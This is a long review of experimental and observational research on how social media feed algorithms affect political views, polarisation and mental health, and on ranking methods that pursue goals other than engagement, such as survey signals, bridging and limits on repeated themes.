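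The table also shows that people who had used the algorithm for seven weeks held much the same views as people who had been using it all along, as one would expect if the effect arrives early and then levels off. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups had chosen different feeds to begin with. The experiment could also have missed a continuing shift, because people who left the algorithm still saw the accounts they had followed. If those accounts alone kept moving them to the right, both halves of the experiment would have moved together, with no difference between them.

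### Which way the feed leans

X's algorithm raised the share of conservative posts from 14.6% in the chronological feed to 17.1% in the algorithmic one, but liberal posts still outnumbered them, making up about a third of both feeds. Nearly half of the participants were Democrats and about a fifth were Republicans, which may explain why liberal posts were so common.

The biggest political change in the feed was in who wrote the posts. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, while those from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. This could matter more than the extra conservative posts. The attitude changes came mainly from Republicans and independents, yet the conservative share of the political posts they saw rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. For Democrats it rose from 5.4% to 9.3%, and their views hardly changed. Perhaps Republicans and independents were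 more receptive to conservative posts, as Gauthier and colleagues suggest, or perhaps losing the news posts affected them more. The experiment changed both at once, so it can't separate these explanations.

The tilt is older than Elon Musk's ownership of the platform. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it ran a randomised comparison with the chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues analysed the results in 2022 and found that the ranking already amplified right-leaning political content. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites this finding alongside later audits with similar results. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment after Musk had bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump.

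In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X in the weeks after the November 2024 election. A language model controlled each account as one of 14 invented people with realistic demographics and politics, deciding what to like and whom to follow. The "For You" feed contained more toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts than the "Following" feed. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning accounts. Like the other audits, this one measured what the feed showed, not whether it changed anyone's views.

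None of this shows that anyone designed the feed to favour the right. Science Media Centre Spain collected expert comments on Gauthier and colleagues' work in *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). In one of them, the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in this setting happened to be conservative content. If so, the same system could push users to the left in another country or another year. That would ease concerns about motives, but the feed could still shift users' political views.

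### Turning down the hostility

Switching between feeds did not change how people felt about the opposing party, but changing the amount of partisan hostility in the feed did. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in November 2025) used a browser extension to reorder X's feed as people read it, which required no permission from X. The study used a language model to find posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation.

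The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained a reasonable amount of politics. After three days of normal use, one treated group had hostile posts pushed far down the feed for a week, and another had extra hostile posts inserted. Each had its own control group. People who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on the feeling thermometer, and people who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American public feeling. Anger and sadness, measured by short questions within the feed, also fell among people who saw fewer hostile posts and rose among those who saw more, but the survey after the experiment no longer detected those effects.

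The first treatment cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, while the second raised it by only 23%, yet their effects were about the same size. This could be a coincidence, because Piccardi and colleagues' estimates are imprecise, with plausible effects for each treatment ranging from almost nothing to more than four degrees. If the similarity is real, a given increase in hostile posts does much more harm than an equal decrease does good, which would fit the asymmetry on X. Nyhan and colleagues had warned of this possibility in their Facebook study, which for ethical reasons reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it.

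The experiment shows that a ranking can make people more or less hostile, but not whether X's normal ranking makes them more hostile than they would otherwise be. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, so a system that rewards engagement probably shows more politics, including the hostile kind. But hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. If that holds generally, engagement ranking would favour political posts as a whole rather than hostile ones in particular.

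The participants also used X only in a desktop browser, and the final survey came one day after the treatment ended. A newer experiment lasted much longer. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a similar extension on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Some of these promoted constructive posts or material that both parties would value, and one added news from credible sources. (A later section looks at feeds that pursue goals other than engagement.)

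Across all five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. For comparison, it had been growing by about 0.6 degrees a year in recent decades. The result was statistically significant, but it was one of ten outcomes tested and only 3,739 people answered the final survey, so it would be weak evidence on its own. It is more convincing alongside Piccardi and colleagues' result, which also suggests that reordering posts by their content can slightly reduce hostility.

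### Weeks of treatment and years of use

These findings conflict less than the headlines about them. The Meta experiments took the ranked feed away from people who had used it for years, and when Gauthier and colleagues did the same on X, they found no political effect either. Opinions changed only when they turned the ranked feed on for people who hadn't been using it, which Meta's researchers didn't test.

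The studies also measured different outcomes. Views on a current criminal investigation are probably easier to change than feelings about a party that someone has disliked for decades. Piccardi and colleagues did change those feelings, but they targeted hostile posts directly, whereas a chronological feed removes some kinds of political post and adds others. The chronological-feed experiment on Facebook could also have missed an effect as small as the 0.03 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found, because Guess and colleagues had designed it to detect effects of 0.032 or more.

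Feeds on X also contain a much larger share of political posts for an algorithm to reorder. For the median American Facebook user in 2020, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed. On X, Gauthier and colleagues classed about half of all posts as political, while Piccardi and colleagues found an average of 17% among the people they screened. Both estimates for X are well above Facebook's, and they presumably differ because the teams defined politics differently and recruited different people. A result from 2020 may not describe Facebook today, because Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, as UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) points out.

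Long-term effects are harder to establish. Cunningham estimates that the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what the Facebook experiments would measure, because they changed individual users' feeds for a few weeks without changing those of their friends and family. A measured effect of 0.03 standard deviations would then imply a total effect of 0.3 to 0.6, equal to roughly 11 to 22 years of national growth in polarisation. Cunningham acknowledges that the multiplier is a rough guess. It shows only that the experiments are compatible with a large effect.

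Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of American polarisation, which had been rising for 20 years before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online, and many other countries with the same platforms have seen no similar rise. These trends are good evidence that feeds did not cause most of the polarisation, though feeds could still have made a smaller contribution, particularly since 2012.

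Researchers also can't estimate a year's effect by simply multiplying a one-week effect by 52. Six months of treatment by Stray and colleagues did not produce a bigger change than one week by Piccardi and colleagues. The treatments were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that the effects keep adding up. Stray and colleagues think users adjust to a changed feed within about three months, which would mean that their experiment had already captured most of the effect on individuals.

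An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand people would not capture effects on everybody else, because politicians and activists have no reason to write differently, and participants' friends still pass on posts that the normal algorithm showed them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses a model to estimate what would happen if a whole network changed at once. In the model, a chronological feed consistently made the debate less segregated, even though Gauthier and colleagues had found no change in individual hostility. An experiment on scattered individuals could not detect such a drop in segregation, though less segregation in a simulated network doesn't mean that people would like each other more.

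People who have never had a ranked feed are the most likely to show a lasting effect, but they are becoming hard to find. Nyhan and colleagues recommend studying new users. A platform could randomly assign new accounts to a ranked or a chronological feed when they are opened, then survey their owners every few months for several years. If the change on X was typical, a gap between the two groups' political views would appear early and then stay about the same size, whereas in a runaway loop it would keep growing.

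## Do feed algorithms harm mental health?

A study in which people quit Instagram tests the effect of using the app as a whole. It can't isolate the effect of the ranking algorithm, or of features such as endless scrolling, because people who quit lose all of these at once, along with their friends' photos. Public debate often merges the effects of the app, the algorithm and the other features. There are large experiments on quitting and a few on ranking, but apparently no trial that removes only endless scrolling and then measures mental health.

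### Quitting Facebook or Instagram

The largest experiments on quitting come from the same collaboration with Meta as the 2020 election studies in the last section. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers offered a random 27% of each group $150 to stay off their platform for the six weeks before the election. The others got $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the experiments measure the effect of five extra weeks away.

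Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks. On an index combining the three answers, quitting Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.060 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041, though this result was not statistically significant after correcting for the many outcomes the project tested. For comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve well-being by an average of 0.27 standard deviations.

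The Instagram benefit was largest for women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations, and less than half that for every other group. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated, but it concerns the group that critics of Instagram worry about most. With Facebook, people over 35 benefited more than younger people.

Phone-tracking data from some of the participants show that people who quit Instagram freed about 20 minutes a day and spent all of it on other apps, including TikTok and YouTube. Their improved mood is poor evidence about ranking in general, because they had partly replaced one ranked feed with others. People who quit Facebook reduced their total app use, but only by nine minutes a day.

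Earlier experiments found larger effects. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment before the 2018 American midterm elections in which people left Facebook for four weeks. Their well-being improved by more than the 0.060 found in the later study. The average across seven earlier experiments was 0.11, and the highest estimate, 0.47, came from a study of just 140 people.

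All these participants knew they had quit, which may have affected their answers. In the 2020 experiments, fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study, and those who took part were willing to leave for $25 a week. People who depend on a platform for company would probably have asked for more money, and they might have felt worse without it.

### Facebook before it had a feed

Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, studied how Facebook's arrival at American colleges affected students' mental health. Facebook opened to colleges in stages from 2004, before admitting the general public in 2006 (American Economic Association, *Social media and depression*, 2022). The researchers matched the dates to a long-running survey of students' health. They compared the change in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with the change over the same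 period at colleges that did not yet have it.

Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Students also became more likely to say that poor mental health had hurt their academic work. The evidence suggested that the harm came from students comparing themselves unfavourably with other people.

Ranking could not have caused this harm, because Facebook at the time had profiles and friends but no news feed, as the blog post *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out. The study is therefore evidence that a social network can harm people without a recommender system. Adding one could make the comparisons worse by selecting the most enviable posts, or weaken them by replacing classmates' posts with content from strangers, such as cooking videos.

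The college study has an advantage over the quitting experiments, because Facebook reached whole campuses at once. Someone who leaves alone may feel better for being off the site but worse for missing what everyone else is doing there. In Smithsonian magazine's *Australia’s Social Media Ban for Teens May Not Be the Best Solution* (2026), the statistician Tobias Dahl calls this loss the "cost of missing out" and argues that existing studies don't capture it. If he is right, quitting alone could help less than a whole school quitting together.

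### Changing the ranking

The experiment on X described in the last section found no significant effect on well-being from switching between the algorithmic and chronological feeds.

The six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues also found no significant effect on well-being. Participants answered five standard questions about their well-being, including how often they had felt cheerful, felt calm or woken up rested. The effect across the five alternative rankings was −0.003 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.037 either way. None of the five rankings had a significant effect by itself.

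People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly when the researchers added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes, but there was no measurable change in how they felt about their lives.

However, the experiment was a weak test of whether ranking harms mental health. The browser extension worked only on computers, where participants spent an average of about nine minutes a day on Facebook, X and Reddit combined. All participants were adults, and most of the new rankings targeted political hostility rather than topics such as dieting or despair. The drop in anger and sadness that Piccardi and colleagues found when people saw fewer hostile posts was apparently short-lived.

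Ranking could also affect mental health by keeping people online for longer. The chronological feed cut Facebook use by about a fifth. If the benefit of quitting is proportional to the time saved, that cut would improve mood by 0.012 standard deviations, a fifth of the 0.060 gained from quitting. None of these experiments could reliably detect an effect that small. But the benefit may not be proportional, because an hour online at 3 a.m. could do more damage than one at lunchtime.

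Endless scrolling may also displace sleep and time with friends, according to Smithsonian magazine. In research cited by *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026), participants felt they had no control over their feeds, which they compared to "dopamine slot machines." They blamed both the interface and the algorithm, but people can't easily tell which one keeps them scrolling. An experiment could separate the two effects by adding a stopping point after every 20 posts to some users' feeds without changing the ranking.

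### Many videos on one theme

The most worrying possibility is a feed that fills with videos about sadness or dieting because a vulnerable person keeps watching them. Laboratory experiments have tested part of this process. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of research on TikTok and eating disorders, covers 22 experimental studies. Two of the articles it discusses examined eating disorder symptoms, and both found harm from videos about eating, such as those showing everything a person eats in a day. The effects ranged from greater preoccupation with weight to urges to vomit. In other experiments, people were less satisfied with their bodies after watching workout videos or thin dancers than after watching control videos.

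In one of the two articles on symptoms, researchers also followed participants for nine weeks. Those who started with more disordered eating engaged more with videos about restrictive eating at the end. Together, the two findings provide evidence for the user's side of a harmful feedback loop. But the researchers chose the videos in these experiments, so the results don't show how often a real feed responds by recommending more of them, or whether the effect then keeps growing.

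A narrow feed can also help people. *Interventions That Use Highly Visual Social Media Platforms* reviews trials with teenagers and young adults. One study found that profiles with body-positive content improved mood and body satisfaction, though another found that seeing attractive smiles on Instagram made people less satisfied with their own faces. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* cites research in which algorithms led people to useful advice, social support and accounts of living with mental illness. Counting the videos in a feed that mention depression would not show whether the feed is supporting someone or making them worse.

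In research summarised by the University of Bristol's *Protecting adolescent mental health requires regulating algorithms, not just screen time*, teenagers often described effects that built up as their feeds interacted with their mood, friends, family and school, rather than a single shocking post. Many understood how recommendations worked but felt unable to change them. These accounts are useful for deciding what to measure, but they can't show how much of the build-up the recommender caused.

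Depressive symptoms and addiction-like use of social media may also reinforce each other. Dolan (2026), in *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike*, reports on a study that followed more than 11,000 American adolescents for five years. It found signs of this cycle in mid-adolescence, especially among girls, but no similar cycle with anxiety. The study was observational, and teenagers can use an app compulsively for many reasons, including messages from friends, so the cycle may not involve feed ranking.

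No published trial appears to have randomly changed how feeds are ranked for teenagers, or for people with depression or eating disorders, and tracked their mental health. *Social Media Intervention Research 2026* (DSIT, 2026) describes pilots that the British government commissioned with 13- to 17-year-olds, but these restricted use, for example to 15 minutes a day, and relied on qualitative research. *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* (Solheim and Wang, 2026) is a registered laboratory experiment on how people interact with content and how it affects their well-being, but its registration includes no results.

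### How an average can hide harm to a few

Most of these experiments report the average effect on everyone who took part, which can be tiny even when some people suffer badly.

Suppose a platform with 10,000 users changes its ranking. Well-being falls by one standard deviation for 200 of them (2%), enough to take someone from the middle of the population to about the 16th percentile, and stays the same for everyone else. The average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations, less than the margin of error of about 0.03 in the large Facebook quitting experiment. If the other 98% instead enjoyed the new feed slightly more and gained 0.03 each, the average would rise by about 0.01, and the platform could truthfully report that the change had made its users happier.

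Researchers would be more likely to find the harm if they looked for it in other ways. Suppose that 5% of users would have serious depression without the change, and that the change causes it in all 200 affected people as well. The table shows roughly how many people a trial would need in each of two equal groups for an 80% chance of detecting the harm, if nobody else's well-being changed.

| What the trial compares | Difference | People needed per group |
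|---|---|---|
| Average well-being of all users | 0.02 standard deviations | 39,000 |
| Share of users with serious depression | 5% against 7% | 2,200 |
| Average well-being in a high-risk tenth of users that includes everyone harmed | 0.2 standard deviations | 400 |

The third method is by far the cheapest, but it requires researchers to know in advance who is at risk. The evidence on this is mixed. In the experiment before the 2018 midterms, people who felt worse at the start benefited more from leaving Facebook, but Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in their much larger 2020 sample. *Less social media usage is associated with improved internalizing symptoms* (Xiao, 2026) describes a study of young adults who used social media heavily and already had problems such as anxiety or depression. Those who cut down tended to improve, but they may have cut down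 because they were feeling better.

Social media probably affects different teenagers in different ways. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health* discusses a study that found sizeable groups with different patterns, but criticises the study's conclusion that social media contributes to mental health problems in most adolescents.

Almost any finding of no average effect could hide a small group of people whom the feed harms, so the possibility alone is not evidence that such a group exists. The same finding could also hide a few people whom the feed helps a great deal, such as an isolated gay teenager who finds friends through it.

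### The dispute over teenagers

Psychologist Jonathan Haidt, author of *The Anxious Generation*, is the best-known advocate of the view that social media seriously harms adolescents. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* mentions his chapter in the 2026 World Happiness Report, in which he argues that this harm is happening on a large scale.

The best evidence for this view doesn't depend on how many hours people spend on social media. Experiments show that quitting helps, perhaps more so for young women on Instagram, and Facebook harmed students when whole colleges adopted it. Teenagers also encounter bullying, sexual abuse and encouragement to self-harm, which hurt some of them even if the average teenager is unharmed. More than 80% of Australians aged 17 to 24 see potentially distressing content every week, often despite trying to keep it out of their feeds, according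 to Ella Moeck, an Adelaide University researcher quoted in Smithsonian magazine. Experiments in which individuals quit for a few weeks also can't measure the effects of a generation growing up with the apps.

Sceptics reply that if social media were a major cause of poor mental health, heavy users would have much worse mental health than light users, and they don't. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson, in *A New Study Finds Reducing Social Media Time Doesn’t Improve Mental Health* (2026), writes that time on social media predicts "basically zero" about young people's mental health once researchers account for personality, family and school. *Does time on social media make teens anxious and depressed?* (Cotton and Gleeson, 2026) also finds only a weak link. Techdirt's *Two Major Studies, 125,000 Kids* (2026) makes a similar case. In 2024 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering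 and Medicine documented harm to individual teenagers but found too little evidence to conclude that social media was causing ill health across the adolescent population.

The two sides' estimates are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Platformer cites a 2019 study of more than 350,000 adolescents in which digital technology explained 0.4% of the variation in well-being, about as much as eating potatoes did. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06, so a teenager whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about 0.06 standard deviations lower. This is numerically the same as the effect of quitting Facebook in the 2020 experiment. One side can call an effect of this size negligible for any one person, while the other can point out that it applies to millions.

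The comparison has limits because a correlation does not establish an effect. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, the results were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign. This weakens both studies that link heavy use to depression and studies that find no link. Many of these studies also rely on teenagers' own estimates of their use. In research using a phone-tracking app, adolescents spent five hours a day on their phones, two hours more than they reported.

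Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which took effect in December 2025, might have provided a better test. After three months, surveys found no change in adolescents' sleep or mental health, but more than 85% said they were still using the platforms. The University of Newcastle's *Australia’s social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026) also reports little change in use among 408 adolescents. Because the ban hardly reduced use, these results can't show what reducing use would do. Even a fully effective ban would test the effect of social media as a whole rather than the effect of its algorithms.

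The Instagram Data Access Pilot should provide more detail. In one of its studies, Australians aged 18 to 25 report their mood six times a day for two weeks, and Meta supplies time-stamped records of their Instagram activity. The project's first published results are due by June 2027. They may show whether people feel worse after certain kinds of activity or turn to those activities when they already feel bad, but the study doesn't change what anyone sees.

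To find out whether ranking harms teenagers, researchers would need to randomly assign whole schools or groups of friends to different rankings on the same app. One ranking could limit runs of videos on a single distressing theme, and the other could stay unchanged. The trial would have to last at least a year and count cases of depression, self-harm and eating disorders as well as measure average mood. If the theme itself causes the harm, serious cases should fall even among teenagers who scroll for just as long, whereas if only time online matters, cases should fall only where use falls. TikTok may already have some of the data, from the users it left without its safeguard against such runs.

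## Can a feed be trained to serve something other than engagement?

Most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement, but many already add other signals to the score, such as survey answers, quality ratings and requests to see less of something. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where 18 people, including staff from seven platforms, compared what they knew about these signals. Some of these signals reduced activity at first but later brought people back more often.

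### Why engagement is a poor guide

Designers of recommender systems hope to learn what people want, but the systems predict what people will do. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Inversion Problem* that inferring what people want requires working backwards from their behaviour to the state of mind behind it, and that most algorithms skip this step. People click mindlessly, and experts make mistakes when they are tired, so an algorithm trained to predict a radiologist's snap diagnoses will learn to predict those mistakes too.

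One example from Kleinberg and colleagues is a "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself. If the owner finishes a packet of crisps whenever one is within reach, and regrets it every time, the pantry would correctly predict that the crisps will be eaten and order more. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the manufacturer sells the pantry like any other appliance, so the company has no reason to encourage overeating. The owner still ends up with a cupboard full of crisps, and better predictions would fill it sooner. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) calls this kind of mismatch "functional" because the system is working as its engineers designed it.

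One way round the problem is to ask users what they want to see (their stated preferences) instead of inferring it from their clicks and viewing. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared the two on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the ten latest from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one, how it made them feel and, if it was political, whether its author was hostile to the other side.

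An earlier version of the paper reports that 46% of the political tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking were hostile to the poster's opponents and 62% expressed anger, compared with 38% and 52% in the chronological feed. Participants liked the ranked tweets only slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones (by 0.18). Yet Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranking.

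Milli and colleagues then made a third feed from each person's ten favourites among the 20 or so tweets. It was less angry and less hostile than Twitter's ranking, but almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side, which people apparently disliked less, stayed about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents.

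The researchers avoided this with a small change to how they broke ties. Participants could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied, and the researchers had been ordering those at random. When they put tweets without hostility first, the feed satisfied people's stated preferences just as well, was much less hostile, and did not show them more tweets from their own side. But nobody used any of these feeds, so the study can't show whether people would have kept coming back. Half of the tweets came from the engagement ranking, which may have left few civil tweets from opponents to choose from.

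A newer study of X, cited in the first section for its finding on anger, suggests that replies are the main source of the mismatch. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 users about 19 values, such as tolerance and dominance, and looked for the same values in their feeds. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), posts from followed accounts tended to match users' values, while posts the algorithm amplified tended to clash with them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they objected to, and the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from likes.

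The pattern was stronger for Democrats. This fits the results from automated accounts that Morosini and colleagues ran on X, where the algorithm increased toxic posts by 80% for left-leaning accounts and made no significant difference for right-leaning ones. Epstein and colleagues describe a runaway loop in which angry replies bring more posts that provoke angry replies. Their data are observational and cover only September and October 2024, so they are good evidence of a mismatch but not evidence that it grows with each round.

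### Facebook's "meaningful" interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would favour "meaningful social interactions" over passive viewing. In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on internal documents that described the points system. A like earned 1 point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a "significant" comment or reshare earned 30. The first section's invented example counted a reply as ten likes, which gave a pleasant post a score of 0.20 and a provocative one 0.35. If a reply counted as 30 likes, the scores would be 0.40 and 0.95.

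The reasoning behind the weights was plausible. Workshop participants agreed that actions that take effort, such as writing a long comment, are usually better signs than a quick like that someone will return, but people also make that effort when they are furious.

When Facebook compared the new ranking with a holdout group, the number of people giving the highest satisfaction rating rose by 0.5%, and a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being, according to internal documents that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In the documents the *Journal* reported, staff also warned that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage to get comments and reshares. A 2019 internal analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were more likely to count as low quality by Facebook's own measure. Mark Zuckerberg had written in 2018 that people engage more with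 posts close to the limit of what the rules allow, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments or shares to rank political posts higher in the feed. The reversal applied only to political posts, and two other platforms at the workshop also ranked political and health posts differently from other posts. The episode is weak evidence about alternatives to engagement, because comments and shares are engagement too. Facebook changed the weights but still inferred what people valued from their behavior.

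### Asking about individual posts

To use stated preferences in a real feed, a platform shows a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" It then trains a model on the answers to predict how any user would answer for any post, and adds that prediction to the post's score with its own weight. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used such surveys.

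Suppose the company in the invented example adds to each post's score the probability that the user would call the post worth their time, with a weight of 1. If that probability is 0.6 for the pleasant post and 0.3 for the provocative one, the scores become 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80 for the pleasant post and 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 for the provocative one. The pleasant post now ranks first, as it would with any weight above 0.5.

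Real predictions are much less certain. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. A model that weak would give most posts similar probabilities, perhaps 0.48 and 0.42 here, and the company would need a weight above 2.5 to reverse the order.

In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook reduced views of misinformation by 12% by ranking political posts partly on predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time." The wording of the question matters a lot. Participants in a workshop had often found that users answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others.

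### Quality ratings and user controls

A post's quality rating is the same for every viewer. Paid raters label a sample of posts, a model learns to predict labels for the rest, and the system raises or lowers each post's score accordingly. YouTube does this with what it calls "sensationalistic tabloid content", and LinkedIn with posts that share knowledge and advice. The ratings depend on the standards of whoever wrote the raters' instructions rather than on a user's clicks.

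User controls include buttons for muting an account or seeing less of something. X's formula already contains predictions of these actions, with large negative weights. But at most platforms, only a few per cent of people use any control other than following. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making its controls more prominent.

Few people use controls such as the X in the corner of a post, but a model can learn from those who do and apply what it learns to everyone's feed. When Facebook trained a model on such actions and added its predictions to the ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. But organised groups can exploit such a system by reporting or hiding posts they want to suppress, so some platforms cap the influence of these signals.

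*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes letting people write instructions, such as a request for more posts on a certain policy, which a language model would apply to their feed. Users could review a log of their instructions and make each one stronger or weaker. This would help someone who keeps watching videos they would rather not watch, because the instructions would express considered wishes rather than habits. Workshop participants liked the general idea but doubted that people who won't press a button would write an instruction.

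### Approval from both sides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts approved by people who usually disagree. To do this, the platform needs to know who approved of a post and estimate which camp each person belongs to. It can estimate this from past behaviour without asking anyone about politics.

Suppose 30% of left-leaning viewers and 2% of right-leaning viewers approve of one post, while 12% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 16% to 12%. A system that scores each post by the lower of its two group approval rates would rank the second post first, 12% to 2%.

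Twitter built a version of this for Community Notes, the corrections users write under posts. In 2022, its researchers found that notes with support from a more diverse group scored better for helpfulness and for correcting false information. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that people of different politics engaged with were much better on average than those popular with only one side.

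Other systems skip the approval data and detect language that seems likely to bridge divides. Google's Jigsaw unit has built models that score text for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. These models can rate a post before anyone has seen it, but they don't measure whether opponents would approve of it.

Bridging can also give people a false picture of what others think. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* describes four studies with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement ranking made participants overestimate how often people post moral and emotional political content. A bridging algorithm showed participants less of this content but made them underestimate how often people post some of it.

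### Limits on repetition

All the signals discussed so far rate posts one at a time, so they don't help when the harm comes from seeing too many similar posts. *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025) discusses the ideas of Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral student at Cornell University who noticed Instagram filling her feed with food and exercise while she had an eating disorder. No moderator would remove a single smoothie recipe, but a steady stream of diet tips can do harm. She argues that engagement can't be used to tell enjoyment from obsession, and that obsession produces the stronger signal.

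To limit repetition, the system needs a theme label for each post and a record of what the user has recently seen. Suppose it multiplies a post's score by 0.9 for every post on the same theme among the last 50 it showed. After ten dieting posts, the next would keep about 35% of its score. In the second section's swimming example, the loop settled when the user got bored. This rule lowers the scores of repeated themes much as boredom would, so the feed can settle even if the user's interest doesn't fade.

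Platforms have apparently published little about how well such limits work. YouTube has described a change meant to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who see the most of it, and TikTok has not released the results of the safeguard it withheld from a tenth of its American users. The closest published test is the Facebook experiment in the second section, where people whose feeds were full of borderline nudity interacted slightly more with the site once they saw less of that content.

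### Language models that score values

A language model can identify the values a post expresses, so a feed can rank posts by values that clicks don't reveal. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users say how much each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's basic values matters to them, a language model labels the posts, and the system reorders the feed to match. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) cites a similar system that lets users choose from 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness.

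A simple version multiplies each value's importance to the user by how strongly the post expresses it, then adds the results. If a user rates tolerance 0.9 and dominance 0.1, a street party post that scores 0.8 for tolerance and 0 for dominance gets 0.72. A gloating election post that scores 0.1 for tolerance and 0.9 for dominance gets 0.18. The system needs no viewing history and could run in a browser extension without the platform's help.

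The drawback is that people might see only posts that share their values. In Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Epstein, whose team built such an extension, warns that it could produce feeds that do little more than echo people's tastes. The Stanford researchers suggest looking for values that people on both sides share, which would combine this method with bridging.

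### Five feeds on three platforms

The largest independent test of these ideas is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit that appeared in the section on political views. Stray and colleagues ran a competition for new ranking systems, chose three of the entries and added two systems of their own:

- The first moved posts up if Jigsaw's models rated them as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
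- The second did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar material.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
- The fourth added posts that broke political stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a conservative position.
- The fifth inserted news from 95 credible sources on topics the user cared about, up to 15% of the feed.

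Polarisation fell slightly across the five feeds combined, but only two had significant effects by themselves. The second feed reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations, and the one with added news reduced it by 0.044. Penalising insults may therefore have helped, but the first two feeds did not differ significantly. Treated users also became slightly cooler towards their own party, and their trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The news feed didn't measurably improve users' knowledge of the news, though the team had designed it to do so.

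The feeds also made people's experience of the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations overall and by more than 0.06 for the feeds that added news or broke stereotypes. The second feed reduced polarisation without making the experience significantly worse, so it is the most promising of the five.

Participants spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.20 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. They averaged only about nine minutes a day across the three sites, so these changes are not trivial. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform may not already be making the best possible trade-off between its own interests and society's. The experiment can't show whether people made up the time on their phones.

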